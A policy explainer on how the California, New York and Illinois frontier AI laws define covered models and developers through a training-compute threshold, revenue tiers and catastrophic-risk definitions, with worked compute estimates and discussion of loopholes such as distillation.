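# How state AI laws define frontier models: training compute, company size and catastrophic harm

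## What a legal definition of frontier AI has to do

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law on frontier AI, the usual name for the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The laws concern a few developers and a narrow class of harms: single incidents that kill or seriously injure dozens of people, or destroy property worth more than a billion dollars. Covered companies must publish information about their models and report certain incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish how they manage the risk. None of the three states requires an official to judge a model safe before its release. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

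A legislature that wants to impose such duties on the few developers whose models might contribute to a catastrophe must identify those developers before anything has gone wrong, and often before the models exist. Nobody can tell from a half-trained model whether the finished one will be able to help someone make a pathogen. In the findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, lawmakers wrote that they wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

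The same statute requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The department must consider whether a person can tell, before starting to train or deploy a model, that the law will apply; how complicated it is to find out; and whether anyone other than the developer can check the answer. These criteria favour things that people can count, since a developer knows its computing budget and last year's revenue better than it knows what the model will be able to do.

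### Model, product and deployer

Suppose a company trains a large language model and uses it to run its own chat assistant. A software firm pays for access to the same model through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) and builds a coding tool on it. A bank buys a help desk that also runs on the model to answer its customers' questions. This example involves one model, three products and at least three companies, and people ordinarily call all of it "AI".

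The state laws apply to the model and to its developer, the company that trained it. The chat assistant, the coding tool and the help desk are products, and the bank is a deployer in the everyday sense of a business that uses somebody else's system. (In the statutes, "deploy" means making a frontier model available to third parties, which the developer usually does.) According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other people's models. Even if the model in the example is a frontier model, the bank and the software firm have no obligations as frontier developers, although other laws may well apply to them.

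The laws have no separate category for consumer products, but they do cover the models those products run on. A developer owes the same duties for a regulated model whether the public uses it through a chat assistant or a bank's help desk. If something at the help desk meets the statutory definition of a reportable incident, the developer must report it once it finds out.

The definitions of a frontier model rely mainly on two technical terms, foundation model and training compute. All three states define a foundation model in the same words, as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A system built only to forecast river levels would not qualify, however large it was. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. A model consists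 largely of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly run data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target and adjust the weights slightly, an enormous number of times.

A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, and it has additional obligations.

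### The coverage test and the definition of harm

Those definitions make up the coverage test, which determines whom the law regulates. The definition of catastrophic risk determines what a covered developer has to assess, disclose and report, but not which developers the law covers.

Under the main chapter of SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it is foreseeable and material and arises from the way a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model. What the developer does must also contribute materially to death, injury or damage on a stated scale, through a single incident in which a frontier model does one of several listed things. Because the definition covers only frontier models, one has to establish a model's training compute before asking whether it poses a catastrophic risk.

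If two models give equally good help to someone trying to make a nerve agent, they pose the same danger to the public. But if one took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and the other 0.8 × 10^26, only the first can pose a catastrophic risk as the chapter defines it, because the second is not a frontier model.

California's lawmakers knew that their legal definition might exclude some dangerous models. Another of their findings is that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future "pose significant catastrophic risk", and that new legislation may then be necessary. Here "catastrophic risk" has its ordinary meaning, because the chapter's own definition excludes risks from models below the compute threshold.

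The reporting rules have a similar problem. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state, such as a loss of control of a frontier model that injures someone. SB 53 also encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. But every kind of critical safety incident the chapter defines involves a frontier model, so on a strict reading there are no incidents involving other models to report. Illinois copied the sentence encouraging these reports, and New York left it out. The problem has little practical effect because the reporting is voluntary, but it illustrates how much the law's other terms depend on which models count as frontier models.

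SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which is in the Labor Code, departs from this pattern by using "foundation model" in its definition of catastrophic risk where the main chapter uses "frontier model". An employee who handles safety-incident risk at a frontier developer is therefore protected from retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger from one of the company's smaller models. The employer must still be a frontier developer, so the chapter doesn't protect staff at a company that has never trained a model above the compute threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses a single definition of catastrophic risk throughout, so its whistleblower protection for reports of such risk covers only frontier models.

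A developer remains covered by the law even if it concludes that its model is harmless. A large developer whose assessment finds no catastrophic risk must still publish a summary of that result. The legislature set the compute threshold itself but left the capability thresholds to large developers, whose safety frameworks must describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

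An obvious worry is that the companies are assessing their own work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the arrangement as a way to get evidence. The companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state relies on them to design their risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The paper also lists which companies to cover among the design questions California still faces as it implements SB 53. It describes the law as partly a way to inform later laws, which makes a rough coverage test easier to accept, provided the test covers the developers with the most to disclose.

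### From SB 1047 to SB 315

The common template came out of a failed bill. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent frontier models from causing catastrophic harms, which it called "critical harms". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. In July, Wiener added transparency and whistleblower provisions to SB 53, a bill he already had before the legislature. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described the amended bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.

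New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models posing certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its coverage test depended partly on spending more than $100 million on training compute, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated an amendment with lawmakers, then signed the Act on December 19, 2025, and the amendment on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

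The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with one that uses California's definitions, effective January 1, 2027. Commentary on the RAISE Act from 2025 therefore describes a coverage test that New York has since abandoned.

Illinois passed its law last and borrowed the most from the earlier ones. SB 315 passed the legislature at the end of May 2026, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party.

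California may take further action. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that the governor's order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. Congress had passed no statute overriding the state laws as of late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

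### What coverage triggers

The table lists the main duties under the three laws. California's are already in force. New York's and Illinois's begin on January 1, 2027, unless the table gives a later date.

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
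| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Alert an appropriate authority to imminent danger of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | Yes | No provision | Yes |
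| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large only | Yes | Yes | From January 1, 2028 |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments to the transparency report | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large only | Yes | No provision | Yes |
| File an ownership disclosure statement and pay a share of costs | Large only | No provision | Renewed every two years | Renewed yearly |
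| Commission an independent audit | Large only | No provision | No provision | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |

The basic transparency report gives the developer's website and a means of contact, the model's release date, languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Only large developers must also include assessments of catastrophic risk. The main civil penalties also apply only to large developers. They run up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York and Illinois up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still publish and report, but faces none of these penalties if it fails to.

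Secondary accounts of the Illinois law can misstate how it differs from California's. California's SB 53 already includes an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates to the employee who made the report, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents these as an advance on California.

The same alert gives confusing dates. One sentence begins with January 1, 2028 and then lists frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and disclosure statements, as if all of them started that day. But the alert's key points put the disclosure statement and the whistleblower duties in 2027.

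Section 99 of the Illinois Act brings the whole Act into effect on January 1, 2027. Only two of the developer's duties start later, the framework in Section 10(a) and the audit in Section 10(d). The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The duties on transparency reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries, disclosure statements and whistleblowers all begin in 2027. Morrison Foerster's duty-by-duty account lists the same two exceptions.

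From January 2027, a large developer's transparency report in Illinois must summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its frontier AI framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until a year later. A company of that size will almost certainly have one already, because SB 53 requires it. A developer without one could argue that it has no such assessments to summarize for 2027.

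## Defining the model by training compute

Under SB 53, a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, in either integer or floating-point arithmetic. The statute also lists the stages of training that count towards this total.

### What the words cover

SB 53 covers a model only if it meets all three parts of the foundation-model test: broad training data, general output and adaptability to many tasks. This matters most for specialised scientific models. A very large model trained only on DNA and protein sequences, for example, might greatly help someone design a pathogen. But its data are arguably not broad and its makers did not design it for general output, so SB 53 would probably not cover it, however much compute its training took.

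The second condition is a count of arithmetic operations. AI chips can work with integers, which are whole numbers, or floating-point numbers, which are stored in a form of scientific notation. The California Legislature named both, so developers can't avoid the count by switching from one to the other. Every operation counts the same, whatever its precision. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers is one operation, just like multiplying two 8-bit numbers, though it is much more work for the chip. A developer that moves to a less precise format therefore gets more countable operations out of the same hardware. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a report from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

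The threshold is the total number of operations over the whole of training. Press reports often present it as a speed. *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?*, an Associated Press story on SecurityWeek from September 2024, gives the figure as operations per second. A cluster performing 10^20 operations per second, a millionth of that speed, would reach a total of 10^26 in less than twelve days.

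Developers usually train a language model in stages. In the first and traditionally the largest, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights using a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to good scores. SB 53 counts the compute from the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. Without this rule, a developer could stop the first run just short of the threshold and call the rest of the training something else.

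The definition doesn't mention the compute developers use for experimental runs they abandon, or for having one model write training data for another, so it leaves open whether that compute counts.

The definitions are harder to apply when two companies train the same model. Suppose company A publishes the weights of a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations, and company B trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so B's version appears to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company meets that test alone. On that reading, the frontier model has no frontier developer, and nobody owes any duty for it. This reading seems closer to the text, but a court could instead attribute A's operations to B, since the counting rule refers to the original training run without specifying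 who carried it out.

### Where 10^26 came from

The 10^26 threshold first appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI, published on November 1, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the federal government on their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models were subject to reporting, and set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations until then. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the interim threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. That lower threshold would have covered the DNA model described above, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

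The section of the order with these figures gives no reason for either. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule the following year and expected to update the technical conditions as the technology advanced (Federal Register, 2024). The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* reported that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the proposed threshold. The order is now defunct, according to the entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Three state statutes still use the order's provisional number.

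Senator Wiener, who had put the same figure into SB 1047, gave the clearest public justification. In a 2024 letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill, he called the threshold "a clear way to exclude from safety testing requirements many models" that on current evidence could not cause critical harm. SecurityWeek also quoted his point that developers had tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities and that the bill would not cover those models. His argument supports setting the threshold above the models of 2024, but it doesn't show that danger begins at 10^26 or at any other particular amount of compute.

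Critics pointed to that gap. Sara Hooker, who then led the research division of the AI company Cohere, argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to require a model of that size. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, said that compute was by general consensus about the best measure available.

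Wiener's argument had also weakened by the time California enacted the threshold. In 2024, no publicly available model exceeded it. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first in Epoch AI's data to do so, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. The threshold no longer separated tested models from an untested next generation, because part of that generation was already on sale. SB 53's findings contain no discussion of the threshold.

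### Working out a model's total

For language models, developers and outside analysts commonly use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, which gives the six in the formula. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those active parameters.

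Take an invented model with 400 billion active parameters (4 × 10^11) and 30 trillion training tokens (3 × 10^13). The first training run takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

This is below the threshold. The developer then puts the model through reinforcement learning that takes another 3.5 × 10^25 operations, which brings the total to 1.07 × 10^26 and makes it a frontier model. The model crossed the threshold once reinforcement learning had used 2.8 × 10^25 operations, though its abilities need not have changed at that moment.

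When the developer became a frontier developer depends on what it planned. If it intended all along to do that much reinforcement learning, it became one on the day the first run began. If it meant to stop early but carried on because the results were good, it became one later. A developer can calculate how much compute its first run will use from two planned numbers, but it may not know how long reinforcement learning will keep improving the model.

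Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark 2024), a note by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, starts from a chip that can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Clark assumes that training achieves 40 percent of that speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Each chip then performs about 2.9 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 34.7 million chip-hours, or roughly 14,500 chips running for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $69 million.

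### How many models cross the line

In a May 2025 report, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed various training-compute thresholds. It counted a model as notable if it was, for example, highly cited, expensive to train, widely used or the best of its time at something. It first projected the size of the largest training run in each future year from investment, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run. It then estimated how many notable models would appear each year and how compute would be spread among them, based on the pattern from 2010 to 2024. Finally, it drew simulated models from that distribution and counted how many exceeded 10^26 operations.

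Besides the median projection, the researchers built two scenarios meant as plausible extremes. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off after the clusters already under construction. In the aggressive one, investment in the largest cluster reaches about $1 trillion by 2030.

| Notable models above 10^26 operations | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
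| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The range is wide, but even the conservative scenario has dozens of models above the threshold by 2030. No newer projection seems to have replaced these figures. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, still relied on them.

These projections are not forecasts of how many models the state laws will cover. Epoch counted only new training runs, so it did not separately count a reasoning model built by further training an existing model. But SB 53 includes later training in a model's compute total, and a developer must publish a new transparency report for a substantially modified version of a frontier model. The projections also leave out unannounced models, which the law can cover. Finally, they count models, while the legal duties fall on developers.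 Regulating thirty models would be a very different task if they came from six companies rather than thirty, and Epoch listed forecasting the number of developers as future work.

### Checking the total from outside

A developer's own records should normally show whether a model exceeds the compute threshold, but *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not necessarily disclose, or even track, the exact compute they use in training. Outsiders have much less information, and SB 53's transparency report has no field for training compute.

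Researchers therefore have to estimate training compute. Epoch AI used three kinds of evidence for its list of models above 10^25 operations, which stops at about the middle of 2025, including published model details and hardware data. Where a developer had published the number of parameters and the amount of training data, it could apply the kind of calculation shown above. For some others, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time. This gave an estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok-3, far enough above the legal threshold that the model would still exceed it if the estimate were moderately wrong.

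When neither kind of information was available, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores. It plotted scores against compute for models whose compute was known, then used that relationship to estimate a new model's compute from its scores. To check the method, it hid the known figure for one model at a time and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI did not use the method for reasoning models, because their scores depend partly on how much computing they do while answering.

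An error of that size can change whether a model legally counts as a frontier model. The list gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If that is wrong by a factor of 2.2, the true figure could be as low as 2.9 × 10^25 or as high as 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the legal threshold. For Claude Opus 4, the list gives a speculative central estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. That range includes the threshold, so nobody outside Anthropic could have told from this evidence whether the model met the legal definition.

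Earlier measures would have given officials a source of information besides the developer. Biden's order required owners of large computing clusters to report their location and total power. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required cluster operators to assess whether a customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model intended to do so. SB 53 has neither provision. Under its whistleblower chapter, staff who handle safety-incident risk can report violations to the Attorney General, which helps a little because an employee may well know the size of a training run. Otherwise, the state depends on the developer to recognise that the law applies to it.

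The uncertainty may not matter much for the largest companies, because their newest models are likely to exceed the threshold by a wide margin and one such model makes its developer a frontier developer. It does matter for a company whose largest model is close to the threshold and which therefore has an incentive to undercount its compute.

### Capable models below the line

The threshold is based on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more capable. This holds fairly well across many models, which is why test scores can serve as a rough guide to compute, but the exceptions are a problem for a law with a single cut-off.

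Ranking models by training compute can put the weaker model first, as OpenAI's models show. Epoch AI has concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 is more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the release of GPT-4.5 as "widely seen as disappointing" and says it added to doubts within AI companies about ever larger training runs. If GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10^25 operations, neither model was a frontier model under the state definition, but that estimate is too rough to settle the matter.

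One reason is that better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations each year. Estimates of the yearly reduction vary widely. Epoch AI cites a range from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 5.3, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range from 3 to 60. The table applies these rates to a model that needed 10^26 operations.

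| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 5.3 times | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could match a model trained at the threshold two years later with less than a third of the compute. At the highest rate, the threshold would be almost useless as a guide to danger within a year, although one constant rate is unlikely to describe every capability equally well.

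Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model picks up much of the larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. SB 53 counts the compute used in a model's original training run and in later modifications. If the smaller model is trained from scratch, the compute used to train the larger one appears not to count towards its total. A developer could therefore distil a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations into one trained with 5 × 10^24, and only the larger would be a frontier model.

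The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to derive a capable model cheaply, including quantization (storing the weights less precisely) and pruning (removing weights that contribute little). These are weaker loopholes under SB 53 than distillation, because a quantized or pruned copy of a frontier model comes from the same original training run, so its compute total should remain above the threshold.

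Small amounts of fine-tuning can also change what a model does without adding much to its total compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the first training stage. Adding 1 percent to the invented model's first run would raise it from 7.2 × 10^25 to just under 7.3 × 10^25. In practice, the rule that counts later training will therefore affect few developers other than those that use reinforcement learning on a very large scale.

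The training compute count excludes inference, the computing done when a model is used. A model can produce considerably better results with unchanged weights by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or by making a thousand attempts at a problem so that another program can pick the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any obligation to inference.

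*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests replacing training compute alone with a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute, a fix it calls straightforward but imperfect. This would be awkward as a legal test because training compute is a property of the model, while inference compute depends on how each customer runs it, sometimes months after release. The same model could count as a frontier model for a customer that lets it reason for a day but not for one that wants an answer in two seconds.

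### Ordinary models above the line

The same advances also bring a growing number of unremarkable models within the definition. Epoch AI expects training compute of 10^26 operations to go from the frontier in 2025 to about average for notable models in 2030. By then, a new model trained with that much compute might be well behind the best models, but its developer would still have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents.

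The Center for Data Innovation objects to this as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. The objection is stronger against the audits and risk frameworks, which depend on a separate revenue test, than against the basic duties. In the short term, a small developer that crosses the compute threshold would mostly have to publish a short document. In the longer term, the burden may fall on the state, which would receive reports about hundreds of models when it set out to monitor a handful.

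The two objections call for opposite remedies. Epoch concludes that regulators facing hundreds of qualifying models would need either more capacity or a threshold that rises. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments must lower the threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Both objections follow from continuing progress, but Epoch's is about keeping the law on the leading models of the day, while the other is about a fixed level of danger that takes less and less compute to reach.

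SB 53's findings lean towards the first aim, since they emphasise tracking the frontier and sparing the smaller companies behind it. Its definition of catastrophic risk fits the second, because fifty deaths are just as bad when the model responsible is two years out of date. No single compute threshold can serve both aims for long. If a legislature raises the threshold to keep the list of covered models short, it will exempt models that are still as dangerous as before, unless defences against them have improved.

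### The case for a first filter

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), an article from the Institute for Law & AI, presents training compute as a way to determine which potentially dangerous models should face requirements such as reporting and evaluation. The article argues that compute corresponds to performance, although performance sometimes jumps unexpectedly. Developers need compute to train their models, they can estimate the amount before training begins, and others can verify it afterwards. Because training above a threshold is expensive, the rules apply only to a small number of well-funded developers.

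The early estimate of training compute matters because developers cannot test a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then its weights may already be on a server where someone could steal them. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations knows months ahead that it must have its reporting arrangements in place. It also cannot avoid the law by designing weak capability tests or stopping them early.

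Verifiability is a weaker reason to define models by training compute under the state laws. An inspector with access to cluster logs could reconstruct a training run and verify its compute, but SB 53 gives no one routine access to those logs, and the compute used to train many models remains unverified.

According to *Beyond Training*, even researchers sympathetic to compute thresholds accept that regulators must supplement them with capability evaluations and monitoring after release. SB 53 partly does this by requiring capability assessments from large developers. When a threshold serves as a first filter, missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one, because the dangerous model gets no mandatory assessment under these laws, while the harmless one only leads to some unnecessary paperwork. This is a reason to set the threshold low, but 10^26 was high when California's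 lawmakers first adopted it.

### Cost floors and distillation clauses

Earlier bills added further tests of the model itself to make the definition more precise. Under the 2024 bill, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations was covered only if the compute cost more than $100 million, at average cloud prices when training began. The developer would make a reasonable assessment of the cost.

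By Clark's figures, his 10^26-operation run cost $69 million, so this second test would have exempted the model. At his price of $2 per chip-hour, the effective threshold was about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, the amount $100 million would buy. But his price assumed a bulk discount, while the bill used the average market price. At any price above $2.88 per chip-hour, the 10^26-operation run would have cost more than $100 million. Two developers with identical models could have reached different conclusions about whether the bill covered them by choosing different price surveys.

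One advantage of a cost floor is that $100 million buys more operations as chips improve, so an ordinary model that has become cheap to train eventually drops out of the definition. This effect would have been slow. Epoch AI expects computing power per dollar to grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has historically grown by a factor of 4.6 a year. The bill would also have raised the dollar figure with inflation. But a cost floor makes the problem of efficient training worse, since a developer that finds a cheaper way to build a dangerous model is more likely to be exempt.

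SB 1047 also had a rule for companies that modify other people's models. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, produced a new covered model, and the company that did the fine-tuning became its developer. SB 53 gives a different result in both directions:

| Invented case | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| One company trains a model with 7.2 × 10^25 operations, then adds 3.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | Unclear, since the bill had no express rule for adding later training to the first run | Covered, at 1.07 × 10^26 |
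| A company takes another firm's 2 × 10^26 covered model and fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25 operations, costing $25 million | The second company is a developer with its own duties | The second company is probably not a frontier developer, having used too little compute of its own |

The newer law is stricter with companies that build one model in stages and more lenient with companies that make large changes to another developer's model. The leniency affects few companies, since few spend $25 million on fine-tuning, but one of them could remove safeguards that took the original developer months to build.

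New York's legislature went further on derived models. Besides setting a $100 million floor on compute costs, its original RAISE Act had a clause covering distilled models, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The clause addresses the gap described earlier because it covers a small model if it was trained on a frontier model's outputs. It would be difficult to enforce against a developer that collected those outputs without permission, since the frontier model's owner and the state might not know where the training data came from.

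California's lawmakers did not explain in SB 53's findings why they dropped the cost floor or the fine-tuning rule. In practice, the change moved the financial test from the model to the company, as a revenue threshold. The immediate cause is clearer in New York, where the March 2026 amendment removed the cost floor and the distillation clause by replacing the state's definitions with California's. That replacement is not evidence that lawmakers had judged distilled models to be safe.

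## Defining the developer by size

Under the state laws, training compute determines whether a company is a frontier developer, and revenue determines which duties it has. A retailer with $50 billion in sales that has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations has no duties. A twenty-person start-up that has trained such a model has the basic duties, and takes on the heavier ones, such as publishing a safety framework, only if its revenue exceeds $500 million.

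### The wording of the two tiers

The California Legislature defined a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a large training run. Its model may not be a frontier model at that point, because the definition of one requires that it "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If the model escaped the company's control halfway through training and injured someone, the company could argue that the incident did not involve a frontier model and that it had nothing to report. The wording allows this argument, but it is weak because the definition of a developer already treats an unfinished model as a frontier model.

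Intention also matters when a project fails. A company might plan a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations but abandon it after 3 × 10^25 because the results are poor. It is a frontier developer while it intends to finish the run. Once it gives up, it appears to fall outside the definition, because it has not used enough compute and no longer intends to. A company that finishes the run remains a frontier developer permanently, because "has trained" has no time limit. It must still report critical safety incidents involving that model, even if it never builds another.

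SB 53's definitions do not include "person". The New York State Senate added a definition that covers individuals, companies of every kind, and any other nongovernmental organization "or group of persons acting in concert". Because of that last phrase, two companies in New York could count as one person if they planned together to split a training run so that neither used enough compute alone. The phrase does not cover a company that merely downloads an unrelated developer's published weights.

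The revenue test applies to a developer "together with its affiliates". An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner, whether directly or through other companies. This rule pools the revenue of a corporate group but not its compute, because the definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention affiliates. The rule also doesn't set a percentage of shares that amounts to control. An outside investor with a 20 percent stake and one board seat would probably not be an affiliate, so its revenue would not count.

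A developer's size is measured by its gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, regardless of losses. The definition is not limited to revenue from AI or from sales within the state. Suppose a frontier developer has revenue of $200 million in 2026, passes the $500 million threshold in May 2027 and ends that year with $1.5 billion. It becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028. Until then, it can release frontier models with only the basic transparency report. If its revenue falls to $300 million in 2028, it remains a large frontier developer until the end of that year.

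The test is harder to apply to acquisitions. If a company with billions in revenue buys a small frontier developer in June, the two become affiliates that day, but the test uses revenue from the previous year. The more natural reading is that the buyer's revenue from that year counts immediately, because the buyer is now an affiliate and had that revenue. However, the small company could argue that the two did not "collectively" have any revenue in a year before they were affiliated.

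### How the line moved

An earlier version of SB 53 put the revenue line at $100 million. The enacted line is $500 million, so a frontier developer with revenue of $300 million was above the old line but is below the new one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, raised no objection to the increase and listed it among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Another change gave frontier developers below the line a less demanding transparency report. The committee's staff explained that two tiers let the bill place stricter transparency obligations on companies with more resources while keeping a minimum for every frontier developer. That reasoning supports having a revenue line but doesn't explain why it should be $500 million.

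In two of SB 53's findings, lawmakers wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also warned of future dangers from models "developed by smaller companies or that are behind the frontier". The first phrase describes companies that are both small and behind the frontier, while the second also covers models from small companies at the frontier. The revenue line gives those companies the lighter duties too, although the lawmakers' stated wish to spare companies behind the frontier doesn't explain why. New York's legislature borrowed much of California's language for its own ten findings, but left out these two.

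The New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B*, the RAISE Act as it passed in June 2025, defined a large developer as a person that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models.

This aggregate test mattered mainly for distilled models. An ordinary frontier model already had to cost more than $100 million in compute under that Act, so a developer that had trained one would almost always have met the test. Distilled models counted as frontier models once their compute cost more than $5 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). A company that had distilled four models at $20 million each would not have been a large developer, but two more at the same cost would have brought its total to $120 million and made it one.

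An earlier print of the New York bill, the State Senate's *S. 6953-A*, required a large developer to have spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model. The definition that passed does not include this requirement, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, does.

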